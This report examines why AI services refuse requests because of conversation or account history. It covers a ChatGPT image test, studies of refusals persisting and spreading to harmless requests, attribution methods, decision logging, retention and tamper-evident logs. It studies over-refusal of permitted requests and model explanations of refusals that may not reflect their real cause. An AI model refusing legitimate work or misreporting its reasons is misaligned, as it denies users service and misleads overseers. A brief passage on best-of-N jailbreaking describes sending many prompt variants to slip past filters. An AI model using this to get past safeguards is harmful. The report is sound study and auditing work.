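The timing figures are the weakest part of the study. They add up to 117 refusals instead of 116, and they cover all 120 requests even though DeVilling did not systematically record times in the first 20 test conversations. The paper also reports four successful pictures in some places and three in another. These discrepancies are far too small to undermine the main result, but they are a reason to be cautious about the claim that the effect does not fade.

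DeVilling offers two hypotheses. One is that ChatGPT stores a flag after the copyright refusal and then blocks every picture in that conversation, and the other is that the image filter rereads the whole transcript each time and mistakes the coffee cup for part of the earlier request. DeVilling takes the fact that the block didn't fade and the unaffected text requests as signs of a flag, and the four successful pictures as a sign of a rereading filter. But all three observations could fit either hypothesis. The earlier request would still be in the transcript ten minutes later, and an image filter wouldn't affect text requests. A flag could let a few pictures through if the service applied it inconsistently.

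Someone with access to the system could test whether a stored flag or the transcript is causing the refusals by removing the opening from the text the filter reads while keeping the same conversation open. The refusals would continue if a flag were responsible and stop if the filter were reacting to the transcript. Copying the transcript into a new conversation that has no flag should give the opposite result. DeVilling suggests varying the length of the conversation, which outsiders could do by adding harmless text until the opening no longer fits into what the filter can read. The cause matters because deleting the offending message would stop refusals caused by the transcript but leave a flag in place.

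DeVilling also concludes that ChatGPT's safety system worked only within conversations, which goes beyond the evidence. DeVilling reports no warnings or extra strictness after 30 copyright violations in one day, but ChatGPT refused almost every picture in the test conversations anyway, so extra strictness would have been visible only in control conversations that took place after the violations. A slower account-level system, or one concerned with more serious risks, could have existed without affecting the test.

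### Has anyone found the same effect?

Nobody seems to have published a replication of DeVilling's test, but some users have described the same pattern. In *DALL·E becomes overly sensitive after one blocked image*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that one blocked picture made ChatGPT block other safe prompts in the same chat, while the same prompt worked in a new one. A customer in another thread, *TO OPENAI*, described an active chat that could not produce any pictures, but also reported entire weeks without any, which is hard to explain with a flag on a single conversation. We can't estimate from these posts how common the problem is, because people rarely write to a forum about chats that work normally.

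A case involving a Google image model shows why users should test the explanation they are given. foraiuse (2026) reports in *Persistent 'Other Block Reason' error on Nano Banana Pro* that requests kept failing with advice to clear the chat or start a new prompt. Starting new chats, changing the API key and removing the reference images one by one did not help. The block disappeared only when the user sent text without images. This would happen if any one of the images was enough to trigger the block, as in the last row of the table above. The notice suggested a problem with the chat, but the cause was probably in the current input. An account flag that affected only requests with images is also possible, because similar images had worked before that day.

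Research on text models has produced mixed results. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether one refusal made the next more likely in simulated conversations with three openly available models. On two sets of sensitive questions, the models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal and about 30% after an answer. This gap was wider than the gaps for the other two behaviours studied, factual errors and flattery.

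Much of that gap probably arises because the researchers put similar questions next to each other, so a question that deserved a refusal often followed another that did. In a further test on one of the models, they held the current question fixed and varied what came before it. The difference in refusal rates was about 17 percentage points on one set of questions and 5 on the other, compared with almost 60 in the main results. These results are not strictly comparable with the main ones, because the main results average three models and the further test used only questions that had received both kinds of response. Still, a raw correlation between consecutive refusals exaggerates how much the first one causes the second.

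The effect also largely disappeared when the conversation jumped between unrelated topics. This is the opposite of DeVilling's result, where a property photograph led to refusals of requests involving coffee cups. A plausible reason is that Simhi and colleagues measured a language model's own tendency to continue as before, whereas in ChatGPT a separate image filter or a stored flag did the blocking. They left refusals out of their tests of GPT-5 and Claude because the providers' filters would have interfered, so the study cannot show how conversation history affects refusals in commercial services.

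Jordan's experiment included commercial models and a refusal on an unrelated topic. When a conversation began with such a refusal, five of the nine models were 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points less likely to answer the next question than when that question opened the conversation. Two were more likely to answer, Claude Opus 5 by 16.8 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 10.7. An engineer therefore cannot assume that an earlier refusal makes later ones more likely, or that it affects different models in the same direction.

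*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) follows refusals through one long interaction, but notes that most studies measure them one turn at a time. More evidence may therefore take a while to appear.

### Can a model explain its own refusal?

The easiest way to look for the cause of a refusal is to ask the model. ChatGPT's replies cited the earlier requests as the cause in 13 of the 30 test conversations. One reply read, "the previous request chain caused the system to block this one". The same explanation presumably applied to the other 17, but ChatGPT's replies did not mention it in those conversations.

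DeVilling sees the statements as a sign that the model recognised the refusals as anomalous, but they may only have been guesses. One way to find out would be to ask ChatGPT for a forbidden image after some harmless chat, so that it refuses for a reason unrelated to history. If it still blamed the earlier messages, its explanations would be very weak evidence of what caused a refusal. DeVilling's controls could not test this because they contained no refusals to explain.

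Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision, rather than just sounding convincing. They have no direct record of a model's true reasons. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they therefore have to judge faithfulness by checking whether the explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour.

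By that standard, explanations have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict what it would do. Prediction accuracy rose for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection and that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for them, partly because the same model can give a different answer and explanation each time it receives the same input. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because an explanation can improve predictions without describing the process behind a decision. A prediction may be enough for a person who wants to know which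 message to remove, but it isn't enough to settle a dispute about what happened.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their general descriptions of when they refuse match what they do with actual requests. This could make a model's account of its own policy more reliable, but not necessarily its account of an outside filter's policy. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain how a change in their instructions would affect refusals, but changes that turned an answer into a refusal were so rare in the training data that the models never learned to predict them. Suitable training examples of history-dependent refusals may be just as hard to collect.

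*You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that most of the models it tested mainly gave ethical reasons for refusing. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92% of its refusals, while three older models usually gave no reason. A model that usually cites ethics might present a refusal caused by the account's history as a moral objection to the current request, leading the user to rewrite a request that had nothing wrong with it.

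Asking the model to explain a refusal is still a quick way to get hypotheses. If the explanation cites an earlier message, an engineer can start by removing that message and checking whether the response changes.

### Tracing a refusal to part of a conversation

Attribution methods try to find the text that caused a refusal without relying on the model's explanation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Feature ablation hides one word at a time and measures how the output changes, which is essentially a but-for test for words. SHAP estimates a Shapley value for each word. Integrated gradients uses the model's internal calculations to trace how the output changes as the input goes from a neutral baseline to the real text, so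 only people with access to the model itself can use it.

On a small Llama model, SHAP identified the alarming words with an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for feature ablation. Ablation may have scored lowest because it misses words that matter only in combination, although the study did not test this. The scores measure agreement with words the researchers had marked in advance as likely triggers, so a method would have scored lower for correctly finding a different word that the model was reacting to.

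Rephrasing the prompts to avoid the words that SHAP identified gives better evidence of whether those words caused the refusals. When the researchers had another model do this, the Llama model answered 98.7% of the harmless prompts, up from 91.6%, and 70.0% of the unsafe ones, up from 68.5%. Rephrasing changes more than the identified words, so this doesn't prove that those words were responsible.

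These tests used single prompts. To test longer conversations, Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a debate for an ethics course, each with 20 prompts that were acceptable in that setting. Models refused more as the conversations went on. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models tested, fully answered 70% of the first five prompts but only 56% of all twenty. The researchers think that small deviations in earlier answers accumulate. Another possible reason is that, after the first turn, the models received only the latest prompt and their last four answers, so they no longer had the description of the setting that made the prompts acceptable.

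The researchers also ran the prompts without the earlier answers. The models were then generally less willing to answer fully, and DeepSeek-Coder's refusal rate rose sharply. So history can prevent a refusal as well as cause one. In the worked example, removing an earlier request can only lower the total. But in a real conversation, removing a message might take away the context that made a request acceptable, and the shortcut of removing events one after another can then miss the best explanation. Starting a new chat to escape a refusal can also remove that context.

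For long histories, it makes sense to test whole messages before individual words. Simhi and colleagues found that the most recent exchange influenced refusals and other behaviours most strongly, and the two before it had a weaker influence, so the latest messages are a reasonable place to start. That advice applies to a model's own refusals. A stored flag could have come from any message in the conversation, and editing the messages won't reveal which one if the service doesn't reread them.

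### Rules that come with a proof

If a fixed rule caused the refusal, an engineer may not need experiments. In *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, Lima, Herasimau and colleagues present a tool that checks a stream of events against a rule and explains each verdict with a proof. The rules are written in metric temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. One such rule could be "refuse if an account sends three flagged requests, each within a day of the one before". The proof traces the verdict step by step to individual log entries. A separate program, which the researchers mathematically proved correct, can then check the proof, so engineers don't have to trust the more complicated software that produced it.

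*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, extends the method to events that carry data, such as a user's identity. Their tool can show the result on screen. *WHYMON*, by the same three authors, demonstrates a rule that detects three login attempts by one user in quick succession. The proof lists the user and the three attempts, which came from Norway, Brazil and Australia.

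The same paper applies the tool to login systems that calculate a risk score for each attempt and then block it or ask for further proof of identity, which is close to a history-dependent refusal by an AI service. The researchers argue that checking whether such a score was right can take a long time because the system multiplies many probabilities. They wrote a rule that detects when a user suddenly changes country and ran it on a short excerpt from a synthetic dataset of 31.3 million login attempts. They chose the excerpt because it contained a known account takeover, in which the user appeared in Norway and then in Romania within about four minutes. The example shows that the tool can explain a correct detection, but it doesn't show how often the rule would wrongly flag someone using a VPN.

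A proof shows that certain events were enough to satisfy the rule, but not that each was necessary. If an account sends four flagged requests in one afternoon, any two of the first three are enough for the example rule to apply to the fourth. This gives three equally short proofs, and removing just one of the earlier requests would not lift the refusal. Lima and colleagues designed their first tool to output the shortest possible proof, since short proofs are easier to understand, but they acknowledge that several can be equally short. A user who received one of these proofs might use an appeal to dispute a request that made no difference.

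Metric temporal logic also has no arithmetic, so it cannot express the running total in the worked example. The calculation can serve as the proof in that case: 0.256 + 0.256 + 0.24 + 0.6 = 1.352, which exceeds the limit of 1. Anyone with the formula and the four scores can check it.

Both kinds of proof use the classifier's output without checking whether it is correct. If a classifier wrongly flagged a nurse's question about overdoses, a proof that counted that flag would still be valid.

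## What to record about each decision

To explain why the service refused the fourth request in the worked example, an engineer needs the four scores, the formula and the limit of 1. An ordinary log keeps the prompt, the answer and a label such as "refused", but none of these. An engineer who scored the fourth prompt again would get 0.6, well below the limit, and conclude that the service had made a mistake.

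The engineer might be able to rebuild the total from older entries, but only if the log still contains the first three requests and the same classifier is still available. A service that logs only its refusals won't have those requests, because it answered them. The log therefore has to include every request that changes the safety state, even if the service answered it.

Even a more specific label can leave the cause of a refusal unclear. OpenAI returns the error code "cyber_policy" when it has temporarily revoked a customer's access because suspicious activity passed its thresholds. Customers with zero data retention can get the same code when a classifier flags a single request. Someone who has only the code can't tell whether to rewrite the request or wait for access to return.

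### The fields of a decision record

A decision record is a log entry that lets someone reconstruct and check a refusal later. The table lists the fields it needs, with example values for the fourth request. R1 to R4 are the four requests, and the time, version numbers and notice are fictional.

| Field | Question it answers | Record for the fourth request |
|---|---|---|
| Request and time | Which decision is this? | R4, 3 March 2026, 14:05 UTC |
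| Current input | What did the service check? | Text of R4; no files, memories or web pages |
| Current score | How risky was this request alone? | 0.6 |
| Safety state before | What did the service already hold against the account? | Total of 0.94 |
| Safety state after | Where will the next decision start? | Total of 1.352 |
| Relied-on events | Which earlier events counted, and how much? | R1: 0.256; R2: 0.256; R3: 0.24 |
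| Classifier and policy versions | Which software and rules applied? | Classifier 2.3; policy 7, which keeps 80% of the old total |
| Threshold | How close was the decision? | Refuse at 1 or above |
| Scope | How far does the restriction reach? | This account |
| Expiry | When does it end? | No fixed date; ends when a new request leaves the total below 1 |
| Action taken | What did the service do? | Blocked the request before the model answered |
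| Notice shown | What did the user learn? | "We can't process this request because of recent activity on your account." |
| Human review | Did a person check the decision, and what could they see? | None |

The total before the decision shows that history mattered, and the total after it explains why the service also refuses the harmless fifth request. Services should store these numbers unrounded. If the fourth request had scored only 0.25, the total would have been 1.002, and the service would still have refused. But if the service had recorded the earlier total as 0.9 instead of 0.94, someone checking that decision would have calculated 0.97 and wrongly concluded that the service broke its own rule.

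Old requests never drop out of the total completely, so a full list of the events behind each decision would grow with every request. Each record can instead point to the previous one, which contains the earlier total and its own pointer. If the service uses separate thresholds for imposing and lifting a restriction, the safety state must also include whether the account was already restricted.

When a language model rereads the transcript, the service can log which messages, memories and summaries the model read, but not how much each contributed to the decision. Finding out which of them mattered still requires a but-for test, which checks whether the decision would change if an item were removed.

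Along with a name, the human review field should record what the reviewer decided and whether they saw the whole conversation or only the flagged message. An outsider would need these details to judge the review. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company logs every time a reviewer opens a retained conversation, but an access log like this shows only that someone opened the conversation.

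### The draft standard on AI logging

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a standard on logging, numbered 24970. National bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft lists what a log entry can include, such as a timestamp, the source, the type of event and the content. Its triggers for logging include user requests, their outcomes and potential attacks, and its suggested purposes include "user redress".

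The draft's most relevant requirement for history-dependent refusals is traceability. Organisations must be able to trace connections between events and log entries, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A company could decide that linking a refusal to three earlier scores is not necessary. It would still have to document why it chose to log certain events, any privacy constraints, how long it keeps data and what happens when the log runs out of space.

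The final text may differ. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage but was not yet finished. DIN, the German standards body, already lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in its project entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but ISO does not appear to have published it. The European version, meant to support the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, is planned for June 2027.

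### Replaying a decision

Replay means running a recorded decision again, with the same inputs and versions, to see whether it comes out the same. For the fourth request, an engineer would:

1. Set up a test account, separate from the user's, with the recorded total of 0.94.
2. Load classifier 2.3 and policy 7.
3. Give the classifier the same input and compare the new score with the recorded 0.6.
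4. Calculate the new total, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.6 = 1.352, and compare it with the threshold.
5. Check that the action and the notice match the record.

The separate account matters because a replay on the user's own account would count as another risky request. A replay straight after the fourth request would raise the total to 1.68 and prolong the restriction.

If the new score differs from 0.6, the classifier or its input has changed. If the score matches but the total doesn't, the fault is probably in the formula or the stored state. Once the replay matches the record, the engineer can run a but-for test by replacing an earlier request with a harmless one. A matching replay shows that the service followed its rule, but it doesn't show that the classifier was right to give the request 0.6.

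The fourth step requires only numbers, so an engineer can do it after the service has deleted every message, but the third step requires the text. This difference causes much of the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting privacy, because a service that keeps only scores can prove that it added them up correctly but not that any of them was fair.

A replay can fail even when the record looks complete, for example because the model or the rules have changed since the decision. Developers often request a model by an alias, a general name that stands for a specific version. OpenAI notes that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the access it has approved, so two customers who use the same alias may reach different models. The record therefore needs the exact version, and the provider must still be able to run it. OpenAI also warns that its enforcement criteria may change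 with real-world usage or new models, and a replay under new criteria would not test the original decision.

Randomness in the score causes less trouble than randomness in the model's own refusals. The earlier requests had left a total of 0.94, so the system would have refused the fourth at any score of 0.248 or higher, and a replay that produced 0.55 would still confirm the refusal. A language model that declines a borderline request 30% of the time will usually answer it in a single replay, so engineers need repeated runs here too, along with the original output and the settings that control randomness.

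External content may also have changed. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the basic version of its web fetch tool returns the page in the API response, and that customers can use it under zero data retention. A customer who discards the response may have to fetch the page again, and its owner could have rewritten it by then. A stored hash would show that the page had changed, but the customer could not recover the old text from it.

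Summaries create a similar gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tools that condense a long history. Anthropic returns the summary to the developer without storing it, and OpenAI retains no data from the process if the developer has turned storage off. If the developer then deletes the original messages, a replay can show that the summary led to a refusal, but nobody can check whether the summary was accurate. The same applies to the notes that ChatGPT carries between conversations, if the notes remain after the chats they describe are gone.

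### How long providers keep the evidence

A complete record of a refusal can contain medical questions, confidential documents or signs of distress. Linking a person's flagged messages also makes them more revealing than when they were scattered through a log. Deleting the messages protects the person from leaks and curious staff, but it can destroy the proof that a flag was a mistake. A nurse whose question about overdoses triggered a false alarm might want the company to delete the question, or might need it to win an appeal. Deleting the question but keeping the flag is probably the worst outcome for the nurse, because the flag can still count against them and nobody can check it.

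According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company normally deletes API customers' prompts and answers within 30 days. When its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to 2 years and the classification scores for up to 7 years. The same periods apply to flagged chats in its consumer apps. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to 2 years, and it retains the classifier results to enforce its policy.

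OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Under zero data retention, OpenAI excludes "customer content" from these logs. It describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from that content, so they probably stay in the logs.

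| What the company keeps | Anthropic API | OpenAI API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Flagged prompts and answers | Up to 2 years | Up to 30 days, or longer if needed for protection |
| Scores for flagged content | Up to 7 years | Up to 30 days, or longer if needed for protection |
| Prompts and answers under zero data retention | None, except flagged text for up to 2 years | None, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
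| Classifier results under zero data retention | Kept; no separate period given | Probably kept; no separate period given |

Anthropic has stricter rules for its most capable models, such as Fable 5.2. *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days, although eligible businesses can temporarily use some of these models with zero data retention. If a customer uses them through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, the retained data stays on that platform, so the company that trained the model may not hold the evidence.

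Anthropic could keep a classifier's score for up to five years after deleting the text that was scored. It does not say whether these scores influence current decisions. If they did, a reviewer could confirm that the classifier had flagged the user but could not tell whether the flag was correct.

In the worked example, this problem can arise within weeks. The total falls only with new requests, so if the user stops for five weeks after the third request, it stays at 0.94. A service that deletes text after 30 days would then refuse the fourth request because of three messages that nobody at the company can read. Permanent restrictions have the same problem because OpenAI's block on an identifier could long outlast the log that led to it.

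### When a block outlasts the content

OpenAI's cybersecurity checks are a particularly hard case because their accumulated thresholds apply even to customers with zero data retention. To apply them, the company must keep at least a count, though it doesn't keep the requests it counted.

When an ordinary customer asks support to restore access early, the 30-day logs should still contain the disputed requests. If the customer has zero data retention, support staff could see that a threshold was crossed but couldn't read any prompts unless the customer sent them. The customer may not know which ones to send. For instance, if the fourth request in the worked example caused such a block, the three earlier ones would look like ordinary successes in the customer's own log.

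False alarms can also add up. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. The threshold therefore seems to apply to the total from separate checks, without any system reading the requests together. Suppose a security company sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. The company would collect 100 false flags a day, even if anyone reading the requests in order would see routine defensive work. OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, so we can't tell whether that would be enough for a block.

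Abandoning accumulated thresholds would leave a security gap. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Each variation may look like a borderline request, and only their number reveals the attack.

Under Anthropic's version of zero data retention, the company may keep flagged text for up to 2 years, so it is more likely to have the evidence when a customer appeals. But customers who chose the arrangement for its privacy lose that privacy when a classifier wrongly flags their text. Similarly, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models, after notifying the customer in writing, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

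Choosing privacy can also make mistaken blocks harder to avoid. In April 2026, organisations with zero data retention could not use Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form, which lets legitimate security researchers ask the company to adjust its safeguards. They had to ask their sales representative instead.

### Keeping evidence without exposing it

The smallest remedy is to keep a short excerpt, such as the sentence that raised the score, and delete the rest. A reviewer could then see obvious mistakes, and a leak would expose less. But the excerpt would tend to contain the alarming words and leave out whatever made them acceptable. For example, it might include the nurse's question about overdoses but not the earlier message that mentioned a hospital ward. Excerpts would work worst for people whose best defence is context, unless they had kept the surrounding messages themselves.

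Another option is to encrypt the full record and destroy the key on a set date, which makes every copy unreadable, including backups. This preserves the context, but the date is hard to choose. In the worked example, the first request initially adds 0.5 to the total, and its contribution falls below 0.01 after 18 more requests. That could take an hour for a busy user and a year and a half for someone who sends one request a month.

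It would be fairer for an event to stop counting when its text expires, because nobody would then face a refusal based on messages that no one could examine. The rule would not work as it stands under zero data retention, where text expires immediately and events could never accumulate, so someone would have to store the text for a while.

If the provider holds both an encrypted record and its key, users have to trust it not to read the record. Under what OpenAI calls Private Retention, the company keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Software could recheck such a record, but a person could properly consider an appeal only if the customer supplied the text.

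The larger providers are moving towards storage that the customer controls. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. It lets customers with zero data retention keep the content on their own infrastructure while automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content in an appeal. Anthropic's September arrangement also lets businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys.

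For a business, this is the best of the three remedies, because the full context survives and the business decides who reads it. It helps individuals less. An employee, or someone using an app built on the API, would have to persuade the business to produce the transcript, and the business may prefer dropping one troublesome user to arguing with its provider. A provider that receives a transcript in an appeal also needs a way to check that the customer hasn't edited it or left out the worst messages.

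## Making the record tamper-evident

A customer has as much reason to check the provider's records as the provider has to check a transcript the customer supplies. Suppose the true total in the worked example was 0.35 before the fourth request, and a bug caused the refusal. The total should have risen to 0.88 (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.6), which is below the limit. If an employee then changed the stored 0.35 to 0.94, a replay would give 1.352 and appear to confirm the refusal. A tamper-evident log would let other people detect the change, although it would not stop the employee from making it.

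Paper records often show physical signs of tampering. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, give the example of a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, which is hard to alter without leaving a mark. A digital file can change without leaving any trace on the disk, so evidence of tampering has to come from the data itself.

### Hashes and hash chains

The hash of a text is a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash whether the text is one word or a library. Changing a single digit of a stored total gives a completely different hash. Finding two different texts with the same hash would take an impractical amount of computation, so a record that still matches its old hash has almost certainly not changed.

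A hash is of little use if the provider keeps the only copy next to the record, because an employee who edits the record can also calculate a new hash, so someone else has to hold a copy of the hash. Haber and Stornetta proposed that people send the hash of a document to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. The service never sees the document, so this also works for confidential material.

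To stop the service itself from back-dating documents, they linked the time-stamps, so that each one included information from the one before. A hash chain applies the same idea to a log. If R1 to R4 are the decision records for the four requests, the chain is:

- H1 = hash(R1)
- H2 = hash(H1, R2)
- H3 = hash(H2, R3)
- H4 = hash(H3, R4)

Editing R2 changes H2, and with it H3 and H4. Removing R2 or swapping it with R3 also changes H4. Anyone who kept a copy of the original H4 can recalculate the chain and see that the log has changed. Haber and Stornetta saw only one way to cheat, which was to fabricate a chain long enough to outlast the most suspicious challenger. A provider that has never shown its hashes to anyone can do this easily.

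*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a way to protect a log from someone who breaks into the computer that writes it. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old one. Because a hash can't be reversed, an intruder who finds the current key can't recover earlier keys and use them to rewrite old entries. The intruder can still delete entries, but a trusted second computer that knows the first key will notice when it next checks the log. The method can't protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the computer records.

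Destroying old keys doesn't stop a provider from falsifying its own log, because the provider controls the computer from the first entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach start from this harder case, in which nobody trusts the log's only author. They require the author to prove regularly that it has not changed anything.

### Checking one entry among millions

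Regular proofs are practical only if they are small. With a hash chain, checking one entry against the latest hash means processing every later entry. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this might take 800 MB of data for a log of 80 million events, whereas their own design needs 3 KB.

It builds on the Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. For the four records:

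- A = hash(R1), B = hash(R2), C = hash(R3) and D = hash(R4)
- AB = hash(A, B) and CD = hash(C, D)
- Root = hash(AB, CD)

To prove that R3 is in the log, the provider supplies R3 and two hashes, D and AB. The verifier calculates C from R3, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If the result matches the root that the provider published earlier, R3 is in the log. If someone had changed the score in R3 from 0.3 to 0.5, C would be different, and so would the root.

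The two hashes form an inclusion proof. Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by one hash, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The proof doesn't include any other record, so a provider could show users the records of their own refusals without showing them anyone else's.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes the best-known system of this kind. Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers, but a careless or dishonest issuer could give a certificate to someone who doesn't own the site. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs built on Merkle trees, and site owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested.

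### Catching a provider that rewrites the log

An inclusion proof is checked against a single root, so a provider that changed R2 could rebuild the tree, publish a new root and produce valid proofs for every entry in the altered log. Consistency proofs address this by showing that a later version of the log contains the earlier version unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

In an example from Laurie and colleagues, a log grows from four entries to seven. The old root becomes the left half of the new tree, so the proof is a single hash that covers the three new entries. The verifier combines this hash with the old root and checks that the result matches the new root. If the provider had altered R2 in the meantime, the check would fail. Proofs for other log sizes can require more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of a million entries.

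The log's operator commits to each version by signing a tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. If no consistency proof can connect two tree heads that the operator signed, the signatures are evidence that it rewrote the log.

An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the regulator and the other to the user. Each version would be consistent with itself, and neither the regulator nor the user would notice unless they compared tree heads. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log can get around their checks this way, so people have to treat each log as a trusted third party. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) still lists the problem among the weaknesses of Certificate Transparency.

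The usual remedy is to use witnesses. The website transparency.dev describes a witness as an entity that verifies that a log only ever grows and helps ensure that everyone sees the same version. A witness stores the last tree head it accepted, requests a consistency proof for the next one, and signs the new one only if the proof is valid. If the user and the regulator both require signatures from a majority of an agreed list of witnesses, the operator can show them conflicting versions only if at least one witness has signed both, because any two majorities share a member.

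Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. Site owners have a strong reason to search certificate logs for their own domain names, and browsers can reject unlogged certificates. AI refusals have no equivalent check, because users see the same notice whether or not the provider recorded the refusal, and no software rejects unlogged refusals.

### A general architecture for signed records

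In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a general version of these ideas called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which so far has mainly been used for statements about software, such as who built a program and which components it contains.

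An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its own admission rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, so anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt later without contacting the service. If a statement is too sensitive to share, the issuer can register only a hash of its contents.

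Birkholz and colleagues compare registration to notarisation, and it has similar limits. A receipt proves that the issuer made a statement, but the statement may be false. Issuers can also register only some of their statements.

Another limit, especially relevant to history-dependent refusals, is that the log may not list entries in the order the issuer signed them, unless the service's rules promise otherwise. If the first three requests in the worked example (0.5, 0.4 and 0.3) had arrived in the opposite order, the total would have reached 1.012 at the third request, and the service would have refused it. An auditor who relied on the log's order could therefore get the wrong result even if every score was correct.

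### A proposed log format for refusals

*Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a format for recording refusals in such a log. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. Revision 04 dates from October 2026 and expires in April 2027. The draft's motivating example is the Grok incident of January 2026, when outsiders could not check whether an image generator's safeguards were working.

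The draft requires the AI service to create an entry called ATTEMPT for every request before any safety check begins. The service must later add exactly one outcome that refers to this entry: DENY for a refusal, GENERATE for a successful answer or ERROR for a technical failure. Because the ATTEMPT is logged first, a missing outcome leaves it unmatched in the log. If the service wrote its first entry only after the safety check, it could quietly omit cases that made its safeguards look bad.

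The number of attempts must therefore equal the number of outcomes. Suppose that a service logs 1,000 attempts, of which it refuses 40, answers 955 and loses 5 to errors. Deleting a refusal on its own breaks the rule, but deleting the refusal together with its attempt doesn't:

| State of the log | Attempts | DENY | GENERATE | ERROR | Total outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,000 | 40 | 955 | 5 | 1,000 |
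| One DENY deleted | 1,000 | 39 | 955 | 5 | 999 |
| One ATTEMPT and its DENY deleted | 999 | 39 | 955 | 5 | 999 |

Kamimura acknowledges this gap and notes that closing it requires a commitment to the whole set of entries, which a Merkle tree provides. The complete log contains 2,000 entries, and a provider that had already received a signed tree head for all of them could not produce a consistency proof after removing two. The earlier *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) draws the underlying distinction between integrity, where nobody has altered the entries, and completeness, where none are missing.

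The commitment only helps with deletions made after registration. The refusal draft suggests registering entries daily in a basic deployment, within minutes where the law requires records, and within seconds for the highest assurance. A provider that registers once a day could remove a pair of entries before anyone else had seen their hashes. It could also write both entries after the safety check and backdate the ATTEMPT, because it supplies the timestamps.

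Auditors also have to match each attempt to its outcome, because the totals would still agree if one attempt had two outcomes and another had none. The transparency service doesn't check the totals or the matches. An attempt without an outcome isn't always suspicious, because the request may still be in progress or waiting for human review. The draft therefore advises providers to document how long outcomes can take.

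Even a log that passes every check may undercount refusals. In the Cursor case, the software displayed an account restriction as a connection problem, and a provider that logged such cases as ERROR would still satisfy the rule. The draft also has no outcome for a switch to a weaker model. A provider would probably record the weaker model's answer as GENERATE, although the switch counts as a refusal in the broad sense used here. A model that declines in ordinary words has also generated text, so the service would have to recognise the reply as a refusal to log it correctly.

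### What the draft doesn't claim

Kamimura states that the log cannot be used to detect requests for which the service never wrote an ATTEMPT. Revision 04 no longer says that writing this entry first "prevents" selective logging, only that it makes some selective logging detectable. The draft offers no protection if the provider and the transparency service collude.

Giving users a receipt with every response would partly solve the problem of unlogged requests, because a user who was refused and got no receipt would have grounds to complain. The draft, however, only advises providers to store the receipts themselves. Giving users receipts would work better for refusals than for harmful answers, since someone who obtained a forbidden picture is unlikely to report a missing receipt.

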